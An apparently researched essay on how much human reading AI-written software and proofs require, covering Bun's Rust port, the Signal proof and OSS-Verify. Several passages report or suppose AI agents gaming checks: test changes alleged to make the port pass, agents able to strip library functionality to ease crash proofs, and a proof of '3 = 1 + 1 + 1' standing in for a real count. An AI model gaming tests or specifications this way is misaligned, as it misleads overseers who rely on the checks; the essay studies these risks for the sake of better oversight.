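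Another regression was easier to see. An agent had set a storage limit to 64 instead of 2,048 and noted in a comment that the number was a temporary stand-in. Bun could then store about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit. Exceeding it also exposed an old mistake from the Zig code, an attempt to use a position just past the end of a block. Rust prevented the program from writing to the wrong memory, but the program still crashed.

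### Thirteen thousand unsafe blocks

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated survey published a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 of them could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, many because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries. According to Sumner, about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks by July, and 78% of the blocks were a single line. Most of these lines use a pointer from C++ or call a C library.

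A reviewer who spent just one minute on each of the 13,365 blocks would need about 223 hours. The blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars* compares Bun with Deno, a similar program that has roughly 3,000 unsafe blocks in 450,000 lines. Bun had about twice as many for its size. The comparison is a little unfair to Bun, because its count includes code that connects it to a C++ engine, while Deno keeps such code in a separate project.

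The bigger problem for a reviewer is unsafe code behind a signature that looks safe. Random Chaos, a site that summarises technology news, describes a bug report about `PathString`, a type in Bun that stores the location of some text. A programmer could create a `PathString`, free the text and then ask for it back, receiving a reference to freed memory. In `longest`, the lifetime connects the result to the inputs, so the compiler can reject a caller that makes this mistake. `PathString` discarded that connection in an unsafe block, so the compiler could not catch the mistake. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a developer proposed marking the function that creates a `PathString` as unsafe, which would at least warn its callers.

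These are second-hand summaries, but Bun also reports in its own survey that some functions are wrongly marked as safe, and it puts fixing them first. Until a team has fixed such functions, a reviewer can't assume that code without the word `unsafe` is free of memory errors. Running the code under Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour, helps to find them, but the Rust project says that Miri checks only particular runs and cannot show that code is sound.

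Some of the worst faults weren't visible in the Rust source code. The compiler assumes that nothing else will change a value while a mutable reference to it is in use, so it may reuse an earlier copy instead of reading the value again. In Bun, JavaScript code called partway through a function could change the value by another route, and the machine code then worked with an outdated copy. Michaellady reports that the agents found 277 suspicious places, confirmed 23 faults by inspecting the machine code and fixed 22 before the merge. If that is right, someone had to read the compiler's output because unsafe code had violated the compiler's assumption.

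Michaellady also describes a security check after the merge that found 36 problems an attacker could reach. The changelog digest *2026 W20* (2026) gives the same number. Some of the problems may have come from the Zig version. The developers dropped three of the automatic fixes. One would have introduced a new use of freed memory, another stored a short-lived reference in a field whose type required a reference valid for the whole program, and the third didn't close the security hole.

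### Critics and results

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that the tests had missed many bugs in Bun's Zig code and so couldn't justify merging a million new lines. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he calls those lines unreviewed and argues that teams get rid of bugs by devoting engineering time to them. Kelley has an obvious interest in defending Zig, and Sumner's employer has one in showing what Claude can do. Kelley's point about the tests is sound, and the 19 regressions support it. But the Rust compiler also checked the new version's safe code for memory errors in a way that Zig's compiler could not.

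Bun's port from Zig to Rust is "unreviewed" only if AI reviews don't count. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on the grounds that Rust's compiler reports many problems before anyone runs the program. It concedes that the team could have restructured the Zig code instead, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

heise online's *AI Porting* reports a further complaint, that the developers had changed some old tests to make the Rust version pass. Sumner says that they skipped or deleted none. At least one change may have been innocent. A test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 nested levels, but the Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully. Still, a reviewer who relies on tests to compare two versions needs to read every change to the tests, because they serve as the specification.

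The results so far are good. Sumner reports that memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB in a test that built the same project 2,000 times, though part of the improvement came from better tools for finding leaks. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and he says hardly anyone noticed. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the first stable Rust release on 20 August, and *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed two weeks later with fixes for 202 issues. The totals in the release notes don't show how many of those issues came from the port.

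Bun had two advantages that most AI-written programs lack. Its tests were in TypeScript, so the team could run them on both the Zig and Rust versions, and its developers already knew the Zig code. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust translation. But the translation is readable more because it resembles the Zig code than because of Rust's types, and the resemblance will diminish as the team replaces raw pointers with lifetimes and reorganises the code in the usual Rust style. Prisma, a company that runs the Rust version for its customers, found it easier to contribute to than the Zig version. Prisma also says that the unsafe code still needs auditing, and that the team should rework the rest in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

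## How much is left for people to read in large AI-verified projects?

The Bun port came without proofs, so anyone who wants to check it must read about a million lines of Rust. In the autumn of 2026, other teams published AI-written proofs about software people already rely on, including the encryption in Signal. Some of these proofs are millions of lines long, but nobody has to read them because a small kernel checks every step. Somebody still has to read the trusted base. Kleppmann's forecast helps reviewers only if the trusted base is short enough to read and they can understand it.

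The older comparison is seL4, a microkernel whose 8,700 lines of C took twenty person-years to verify. Building it took only about two, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*. The verification work probably also served as a check on the specification, because people who spend years proving code against a specification get to know it well and are likely to notice if it requires something odd or makes a theorem suspiciously easy. When AI agents write the proof, nobody learns the specification along the way, so someone has to set aside time to read it.

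### Signal's encryption

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system in which people and AI agents verify software together. The company had used it on libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents ran on the AI model Gemini 4 Carbon and worked on the compiled program, not the source code. A proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. But it does require a description in Lean of how the processor, its memory and the operating system behave, and agents drafted that description too.

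The theorems cover two parts of Signal's protocol. One, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The other, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during a conversation. Someone who steals the keys on a phone today shouldn't be able to work out yesterday's keys. They should also lose access to later messages after a fresh key exchange, unless they still have access to the phone's secrets. A specification has to state such conditions exactly, and a reader has to know which ones to expect.

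The "PQ" in PQXDH stands for "post-quantum". Libnanews explains that the protocol is described as providing secrecy against quantum computers, but proof of who is at the other end still depends on an older assumption. A reviewer who sees "post-quantum" in a theorem's name might wrongly conclude that a quantum computer couldn't impersonate a user. To find out what the theorem guarantees, she has to read its assumptions about the attacker.

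The whole proof has about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Around 1.2 million deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and the other 5.3 million connect the specification to the machine instructions. According to Libnanews, the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust or check themselves, which is 0.4% of the total.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. After writing the proofs, the agents audited them and flagged about 1% of "the codebase" for people to look at again. "Codebase" could mean Signal's code or the Lean files. ETV Bharat adds that Lean checked the rest automatically, which suggests the Lean files. But 1% of 6.5 million lines is 65,000, two and a half times the trusted part.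 The agents may also have flagged passages outside the trusted part, or the 1% may be the trusted part's 0.4% rounded up.

The 26,000 lines are a better reading list than the agents' list, because a tool can trace the definitions a theorem depends on from its statement, while an agent won't flag a bad definition it overlooks. The agents' list may still help a reviewer decide where to start.

### How long 26,000 lines take

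At an assumed rate of 100 lines of specification an hour, an expert would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the trusted part. Reading the whole proof at the same rate would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

In the experiment with Python assertions, programmers took about two minutes to judge each assertion, and most assertions were short. That was a different task, but at two minutes a line, 26,000 lines would take 867 hours, or almost 22 weeks of full-time work. Even at that pace, the programmers missed half of the incorrect assertions. People can probably read a description of a processor faster, since many instructions follow the same pattern. They can also test the description by running the same instructions on a real processor and comparing the results.

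The project took four weeks, long enough for two people reading full time to cover 26,000 lines at the faster pace, or for six to do so at the slower one. So it is quite believable that experts reviewed every specification. It is less clear whether they read the description of the processor and operating system as carefully as the security properties. An error in that description could matter just as much, because the proofs might then not hold for a real phone.

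DeepMind's team agrees that reading and writing specifications is now the main work. The team wrote in its paper that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications", according to Tom's Hardware. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired they don't want AI systems to both set the goals and write the proofs, which he compared to candidates writing their own exam.

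The team also tested whether its specification could catch real mistakes. They put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. If the specification had been too weak in these places, the buggy versions would have satisfied it. This is better evidence than an expert's opinion that the specification looks complete. But the test covers only two bugs, both chosen by the team, so it can't show how the specification would do against a mistake nobody has thought of.

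Comparing the four weeks with the twenty person-years for seL4 also makes the work look more impressive than it was. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Google has not disclosed what the work cost.

### What the Signal proof leaves out

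The agents verified a version compiled for Linux on Arm processors, with a little supporting code around it. An iPhone runs a different compiled version, and a proof about one binary doesn't automatically hold for another. The researchers' claim, quoted by ETV Bharat, that the proof covers the exact code running on devices is therefore too strong if it means every phone.

The proof doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app either. If an attacker added code that copied messages before the library encrypted them, the theorems about the library would still be true. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean started a project called Signal Shot to verify the protocol and the whole app.

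The proof also relies on contracts and assumptions to describe the basic cryptographic functions instead of verifying them. Suppose libsignal calls a function that should turn a secret into a new key, but a bug makes it give everyone the same key. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes that the function meets its contract, but the messages would be easy to read.

### Cryptography with a published standard

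Other teams are verifying this lower layer. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* covers functions such as SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of any data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key and is meant to resist quantum computers. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same approach for SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library. The team writes the algorithm from a published standard as a formal specification, a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into a formal model in Lean, and a proof shows that the model meets the specification.

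According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems, an average of about 25 lines each. Only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs. The researchers estimated the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and AI models. At that rate, proofs for code the size of seL4 would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The real figure could be much higher because a microkernel is a very different program, but twenty person-years of expert work would cost millions.

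The 125,000 lines don't include the theorem statements or auxiliary definitions, which are the parts a reviewer would want to read. As in the Fermat proof, she can skip statements that are only intermediate steps, but she needs to read the theorems about functions that other programs call and every definition those theorems use.

She can also compare them with the ML-KEM standard, which sets out the algorithm step by step. A reviewer of a billing program seldom has a public document that specifies precisely what the program should do. Whoever translates a standard still has to make choices, such as what kind of number each variable holds, and a wrong choice can make a theorem vacuous. DeepMind's team found that writing specifications against real code stress-tested the published literature, which suggests that published descriptions aren't always exact enough to copy.

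This approach puts more trust in the tools than DeepMind's does, but nobody has to check thousands of lines about a processor. The proof is about the formal model that Aeneas produces, so an error in Aeneas or in the Rust compiler could make the running program differ from the verified model. Neither approach covers everything that matters in cryptography by default. For example, a function can compute exactly what the standard describes and still leak a key through its running time, unless the team states and proves a separate property about timing.

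### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, avoided writing any specifications. Their project, OSS-Verify, began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Each library has at least one harness, a short function that passes the random bytes to the library. Many open-source projects already maintain harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service.

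Lim and colleagues explain how OSS-Verify turns a harness into a theorem. It compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, and adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then combines the program with a formal model of RISC-V processors and Linux processes and automatically generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

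The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB and every operating system response that the formal model allows. Ordinary fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. According to RBC-Ukraine, one of the bugs the project found in an image decoder needed an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and the proof then covers that too.

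The team proved such theorems for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, so 239 would total about 143 million. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a somewhat higher figure in its title, which would be consistent with this estimate if a few proofs are much longer than the typical one. Both totals are more than twenty times the length of the Signal proof.

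But there is little to read. Even if the harnesses averaged 100 lines, which is probably an overestimate, all 239 together would be shorter than the trusted part of the Signal proof. The formal model of the processor and operating system is the same for every library, so one careful review could cover all of them.

The reviewer also has to read the agent's changes to the library. When the agent found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. This means the agent could make it easier to prove that a library never crashes by removing functionality. To discourage this, OSS-Verify penalises changes, gives the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for an audit. The project found hundreds of bugs, so the log must be long. The theorem also applies only to the repaired version, so someone who still runs the old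 one has no proof and may have the bug.

### A correct proof of too little

Lim and colleagues think that these theorems promise much less than the word "verified" suggests. Their example is a small invented library that reads data from a stream. A program opens the stream, asks for some bytes, perhaps asks for more, and closes it. The library has to make sure that nobody reads past the end, and it does so with a line like this:

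```
if (len > total) len = total;
```

Here `len` is the number of bytes the program requests, and `total` is the length of the stream. The line should compare `len` with the number of bytes left, not with `total`. If a program requests 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream, it gets bytes 0 to 39. If it then requests another 40, the check passes because 40 is less than 64, and the library copies bytes 40 to 79, reading 16 bytes past the end.

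The harness for this library opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the number of bytes left equals the total, so the line is right. A proof that the harness never crashes on any input would therefore be correct, but a real program that reads twice could still hit the bug.

A reviewer could discover this by reading the harness, which is only a few lines long. But she would have to ask what the harness never does, and people are bad at noticing what is missing from a specification. It would be easier if she knew how programs normally use the library. The library's maintainers know this, but they wrote the harness to find crashes quickly, not to define what the library guarantees.

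To see how much the real harnesses leave out, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries for which the project has released proofs. On average, only 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs appear in its harnesses. The figure is 58% for the compression library zlib, 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON, and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish. Even the few harnesses that include every function may call them in only one order.

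The researchers have a competing proposal, so they have a reason to stress these weaknesses. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the libraries are free of bugs. According to RBC-Ukraine, the company warns that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in that proof. The project also found real bugs. Still, the harness mentions 58% of zlib's functions, and a user who hears that zlib is "verified" is unlikely to ask which ones.

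Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions. It can open, read and close the stream in whatever order and as often as the input specifies, but it skips steps that no well-behaved program would take, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about this harness would cover every program that follows the library's rules. In the example, the second read would make the proof fail.

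AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the average share of functions covered rose to 89.3%. The researchers then reviewed the harnesses by hand, in what they describe as a light inspection, and never had to rewrite one. The agents may have done well, but the experiments on how people read specifications suggest that the reviewers could also have missed something.

Lim and colleagues also left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet connections, because they didn't want to rely on a specification nobody had reviewed. Each library offers more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for all of them would have been too large to review properly. Errors in such libraries can do serious damage, so the limit on what people can read applies where a proof would be most useful. A team could divide the functions into smaller groups, but it would then have to consider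 how the groups affect each other.

So far, these harnesses are only a challenge to other researchers. Their proofs will be harder because the number of calls is unlimited, so the prover has to find an invariant that every call preserves. In the example, the position in the stream must never exceed the stream's length, and the faulty line breaks this rule.

### What decides the amount of reading

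The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much people have to read. Together, the 239 crash proofs are far longer than the Signal proof, but each proves a simple claim, and a short harness contains most of what is specific to that claim. The Signal proof needs thousands of lines of specification because secrecy is complicated to define. The definition has to cover what the attacker can see, which keys the attacker may steal, and when.

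| Software | What the theorems claim | What people have to read | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's encryption library | Messages stay secret and authentic under certain attacks | About 26,000 lines of specification and machine description | Cryptographic protocols, Lean, Arm processors |
| Cryptographic functions in Rust | The code computes what the specification describes | Specifications, definitions and main theorems | The published standards, Lean |
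| 123 open-source libraries | The programs in 239 harnesses don't crash | The harnesses, one formal model of the machine, and the repairs | C, RISC-V, and how other programs use each library |

Line counts can also mislead because they include generated text that nobody would read. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. It has about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for seL4. But about 57,000 of the 221,000 lines for RISC-V are generated, and most of those are a copy of the compiled program in a form that Lean can use. Somebody still has to check that the right program was copied.

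An earlier version of the engine had 4,400 lines of C and a ratio of 45 to 1. The ratio rose mainly because the developers made the engine faster with clever shortcuts that needed long proofs. Work like this should add little to what a reviewer has to read, since a faster engine should still give the same answers. This is the best case for Kleppmann's forecast, because the code can become more intricate and the proof longer while the specification stays almost the same.

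New features are different because they change what the program should do. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Apple has verified a cryptographic library but updates it cautiously because the audits take so long. It also describes an AI tool that completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. Similar work had taken three specialists five months. If agents can renew a proof in an afternoon but experts need six weeks to read the specification, the reading time limits how often the team can release a new version. The experts can save time by reading only the changed lines, but a small change in a definition can alter the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

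A team under that pressure may be tempted to let AI systems write the specifications and to read them quickly or not at all. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this could give developers a false sense of security. They sell human expertise in verification, so they aren't neutral, but they also know from experience how much of the seL4 work went into deciding what to prove.

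## What makes a specification easier to check?

If reading time limits how often a team can release software, the team can try to reduce the amount of reading or make it easier. Researchers and companies have tried shorter theorems, worked examples, diagrams and English paraphrases. Most of these help people follow a specification. Few experiments have tested whether they also help people notice a missing requirement, which is a harder question to answer.

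### Shorter statements and shared definitions

Moving the content into definitions makes any specification short. The two sorting postconditions become a single line, `ensures SortedCopy(a, b)`, once a definition of `SortedCopy` contains them. A reviewer who has never seen that definition must still read it, but the short form saves a lot of reading if someone has already reviewed the definition carefully and forty functions use it.

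In *Lean-QuantumAlg*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading this saves. They built a Lean library for quantum algorithms, and AI agents used it to write nine algorithms with proofs. Each proof ends in a theorem called `main`, which states that some algorithm solves a given problem. The reviewer reads that theorem, a description of the machine's basic operations, and the definition of the problem, which covers which inputs count, what a right answer is, and how many operations the algorithm may use. She doesn't need to read the algorithm or the proof, because Lean checks them.

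Once people have audited the shared library, less than 1% of the code behind each algorithm still needs a human reader. The approximate line counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Algorithm | All lines | To read if the library is already audited | To read if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch–Jozsa, a textbook example | 25,858 | 44 (0.17%) | 3,100 (11.86%) |
| Quantum attack on RSA-2048 encryption | 192,975 | 830 (0.43%) | 4,400 (2.29%) |
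| Quantum attack on P-256 cryptography | 309,481 | 280 (0.09%) | 4,400 (1.41%) |

A smaller percentage doesn't mean there is less to read. In the last column, the share falls from 11.86% to 1.41% even though the number of lines to read goes up, because everything else grows faster. A long-winded proof would lower the share further. Zhang and colleagues admit that parts of the AI-written code repeat arguments or contain unnecessary definitions. They also stress that line counts don't measure how long a review takes or how hard the lines are to understand. They say the statements are still difficult to follow and would benefit from clearer names and simpler forms.

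Shared definitions can also rule out a fault in advance. Three operations called CNOT gates are enough to swap two qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. An AI agent that has to prove this number of operations might prove that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which is true but has nothing to do with the circuit. In Lean-QuantumAlg, the definition of "solves" calculates the count from the same run of the same circuit that has to produce the right answer, so an unrelated sum can't serve as the proof. The reviewer has to check this definition only once.

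For each new problem, the reader still has to ask whether the budget is too generous or the permitted inputs are too few. One of the nine theorems covers every precision from 0 bits upwards, but at 0 bits the problem permits no inputs, so the theorem is vacuous there. This gap is harmless, but someone who read only `main` wouldn't see it.

In ordinary software, one statement about a whole data structure can sometimes replace many about its parts. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that a single well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. For example, one line can require every operation that changes an address book to keep it in alphabetical order. But that line doesn't specify what else each operation should do, so an operation that wrongly deleted every address would still satisfy it.

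A specification is also easier to check if it follows the wording of a published standard. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the official descriptions of internet protocols into 3D, a small language for message formats. A compiler then generates a program that reads messages in that format and is proved to match the 3D description. The developers have done this for 20 formats. As with ML-KEM, a reviewer can compare the formal text with the standard and see if any paragraph has no counterpart.

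This works less well when every paragraph has a counterpart but one counterpart means something slightly different. Programmers who matched assertions to descriptions were also weakest at catching such differences. If the agents misread the standard, the generated program will still be free of memory errors, but it may accept the wrong messages.

### Asking about single results

People often fail to notice what a specification permits, but they are much better at judging a particular result. Almost anyone would immediately say that a function sorting 3, 1, 2 should not return an empty list. Several tools therefore search automatically for results like this that a specification permits.

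Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, test specifications without running the program. Each test gives an input, such as 3, 1, 2, and the expected result, 1, 2, 3. The verifier must prove from the specification alone that the function returns this result. The proof succeeds with the full sorting specification but fails with the weak one, because the weak one also permits the empty list and many others. They used the method to find and repair gaps in an AI-written formal version of a well-known algorithms textbook.

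These proofs take milliseconds in Dafny or Verus but are slow and resource-intensive in Lean. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a blog post with Yueyang Feng, Sergey (2026) describes a less demanding method, property-based testing, which generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. Programmers normally use it to test code against a specification they trust, but Sergey and Feng use it to test the specification.

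The tool starts from an input and its intended result. It first checks that the precondition allows the input, then that the postcondition accepts the intended result. A failure at the second check means the specification is too strict. Finally, the tool looks for a different result that the postcondition also accepts, which would mean the specification is too weak. Random results rarely expose a weak specification because most are obviously wrong, so the tool makes small changes to the intended result, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list.

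Sergey and Feng tried this on 292 Lean specifications from VERINA and CLEVER, two leading collections whose developers had already vetted the specifications. It flagged 31 as too weak. CLEVER's developers acknowledged all 18 problems found in their collection, and VERINA's developers repaired nearly all of the 13 found in theirs.

One of the faulty specifications is for a function that finds the last position of a number in a sorted list and returns -1 if the number isn't there. It requires that if the result is 0 or more, the number is at that position and nowhere later, and that if the result is -1, the number isn't in the list. The testing tool tried an empty list and the number 0, and found that the specification accepts position 0 as well as -1. An empty list has no position 0, but the Lean lookup used here returns a default value for a missing position, which for whole numbers is 0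 and so matches the number sought. The specification also accepts -2, because it sets no condition on results below -1. Adding a line that requires the result to be at least -1 and less than the length of the list fixes both faults.

A person reading the original lines would have to know about Lean's default value and think of a negative number that no sensible program returns. With the tool's output, she only has to decide whether -2 is an acceptable answer.

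The method assumes that each input has one right result, which isn't always true. A common step in sorting, for example, puts the small numbers before the large ones in any order, so a good specification of that step accepts many results. Somebody also has to check that the intended results are right, especially if an AI model supplied them. Testing can't detect a specification that merely repeats the program, and it can miss faults in cases it didn't try. All 292 specifications were for small, self-contained tasks. A specification of secrecy, like Signal's, can't be reduced to pairs of inputs and results.

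Still, automatic tests have caught faults that experts missed. Lahiri gives the example of a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Slightly simplified, its main line was:

```
  ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (x in a && x in b)
```

The `==>` requires only that everything in the result occur in both lists, so an empty result passes even when the lists share elements. Replacing it with `<==>` fixes this by also requiring every shared element to be in the result. In the experiment with Python assertions, the assertion that fooled the most programmers was for the same task and also accepted an empty list.

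Gabriela Moreira runs the specification company Quint. In TechRadar's *Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more*, she worries that developers now keep designs for AI systems mostly in text files that they can read but not run. Her company has an interest in designs that can be run, but the results from VERINA and CLEVER support her concern.

### Can people answer the questions?

A tool that asks people about single results depends on them answering correctly. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a tool called TiCoder. An AI model writes several candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half, so that either answer will eliminate many of them. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs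 that are inconsistent with the answer.

Suppose a user has asked for a function that recognises two lower-case words joined by an underscore, and some candidate functions also accept three words. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. If the answer is no, TiCoder discards the candidates that accept it.

Fifteen people each did three tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong ones, and the correct one came from a public collection of programming problems. They used a different version of the tool each time:

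| What the person did first | Correct answers | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all five programs appeared at once | 40% | 45 |
| Judged two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the expected results of two tests | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement from 40% to 64% was not. Neither version took people significantly longer than the plain list.

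In one task, people found it harder to supply a result than to judge one. The function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 agreed that it was right, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had suggested 3, the people who only judged the test might have missed the mistake. A wrong answer does more damage here than in an ordinary review, because the tool then discards every correct program.

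The study had only 15 participants. Lahiri calls them professional developers in his summary, but nine gave academia as their occupation. Part of the gain must come from the tool removing one or two wrong programs before people started reading. In a larger simulation, asking the simulated user up to five questions raised the share of tasks that AI models got right by about 46 percentage points, but that user never made a mistake.

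TiCoder asked users about ordinary program tests, but the same kind of question would also suit formal specifications. If an AI system drafts two versions of the sorting contract, one with the `multiset` line and one without, a tool can look for a result that only one version accepts and ask the user about it. The user then doesn't have to notice that a line is missing. But if both drafts lack the line, the tool won't find a difference to ask about.

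### Diagrams and visualisers

A tool can change how a specification looks without changing what it contains. *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification* (Razali, Snook and colleagues, 2007) compared two ways of presenting the same content to 41 computer science students. One was plain text in B, a formal language related to Z. The other, UML-B, combined B with diagrams from the Unified Modelling Language, which many programmers learn. In the diagrams, boxes stood for kinds of object, and arrows showed how an object moves from one state to another. The text versions were five pages each.

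Every student worked with both notations, on different systems, and answered questions about symbols, inputs and outputs, and how the specification related to the real world. They also had to modify it. Razali and colleagues divided the marks by the minutes taken. With diagrams, students earned 0.75 marks a minute on average, compared with 0.66 for text. On the modification question alone, the rates were 0.98 and 0.68. Both differences were statistically significant. (The paper's claim that diagrams were "up to" 16% and 50% easier misreads its own figures, which are upper limits of 0.16 and 0.50 marks a minute.)

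The students had spent nine hours learning B and only one learning UML-B. Of the 34 who gave an opinion, 15 preferred the text, 10 preferred the diagrams and 9 liked both. Some complained that the diagrams scattered the information. Many students were therefore faster with the notation they liked less, which is another reason not to rely on reviewers' own impressions of what helps.

None of the questions asked whether the specification was wrong. A state diagram might well help readers find some faults, since a state with no arrow leading out is easy to see. But the exact conditions were still written in B beside the diagrams, so a `<` that should be a `<=` would be just as hard to spot as without them.

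*REVIS* (Wang, MacLaren and Coblenz, 2023) describes an editor extension for Rust that draws a value's lifetime as a bar beside the code, with an arrow at the line that uses the value too late. Only three students used it in the trial, and they encountered just five error messages that it could draw, so nobody knows whether it helps. It also draws only errors reported by the compiler, so it can't help someone review AI-written Rust that already compiles. A tool that drew lifetimes in working code could be more useful to reviewers, for example by showing how long the program holds a lock.

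Anthropic has released an interactive visualiser for formal statements with FlashProve, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the system exists as a research paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three agree. Somebody has to go through the Lean statements by hand, and the visualiser is meant to make this easier.

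The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference, and it agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. That comparison tested the two programs against each other, but it didn't test whether the Lean statements express what the paper claims. Help Net Security doesn't mention testing whether the visualiser helps people find a mismatch.

### Back into English

Kleppmann hoped that AI agents would translate between formal and ordinary language. Lahiri lists explanations in ordinary language among the ideas researchers have largely left unexplored. In the experiment with Python assertions, such explanations didn't make people more accurate.

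The blog post on property-based testing contains a good example of the danger. It imagines that an AI model has written a sorting specification whose second condition looks roughly like this:

```
∀ i, 0 < i < arr.size → arr.count arr[i] = result.count arr[i]
```

The post translates the condition into plain English as "every element of `arr` also appears in `result`." It then shows that the condition is too weak, because `result` may contain extra numbers. But list positions start at 0, and the condition covers only positions greater than 0, so it skips the first element. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the specification accepts 1, 2 as the sorted list, although the English version requires the 3.

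The missing `=` may be a slip in an invented example, but the translation matches what a reader would expect from a sorting specification, so she would have no reason to go back to the formula. The post's testing method would have caught the slip, because one of the small changes it tries is deleting an element from 1, 2, 3.

A translation can also be accurate word for word and still hide a fault. The line about the last position in a list could fairly be translated as "The element at that position is the number sought." An English reader would assume that the position exists, but Lean supplies a default value when it doesn't. The translator would have to know this and think it worth mentioning for the reader to see the fault.

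Sometimes the English is too vague to distinguish a right specification from a wrong one. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one 2 (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove both (1, 3, 4). These two functions have different formal specifications, but "the result contains no duplicates" describes both, so it will seem right to the user whichever one they want.

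An AI translator that has seen the original request is especially likely to repeat it instead of describing what the specification says, just as human readers tend to see the requirement they expect. A team can reduce this risk by giving the translator only the formal text, including definitions, and replacing names such as `Ordered` with neutral ones. It can also ask for the worst program the specification permits. For the weak sorting specification, the answer should be a program that always returns an empty list, which would alarm a reviewer far more than the accurate paraphrase "the result is in order". These precautions are plausible, but researchers still need to test them on people.

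### What AI models should do as authors

AI developers have given their models some general guidance on making their work easy to oversee, but it doesn't settle whether a short theorem with ten unfamiliar definitions is more legible than a long one with none. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to give a lot of weight to keeping its work legible to people when it helps to develop AI. It also says that because Claude works so quickly, it may have to take active steps to let people oversee what it does. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asks agents to limit the side effects of their actions and to tell users about them.

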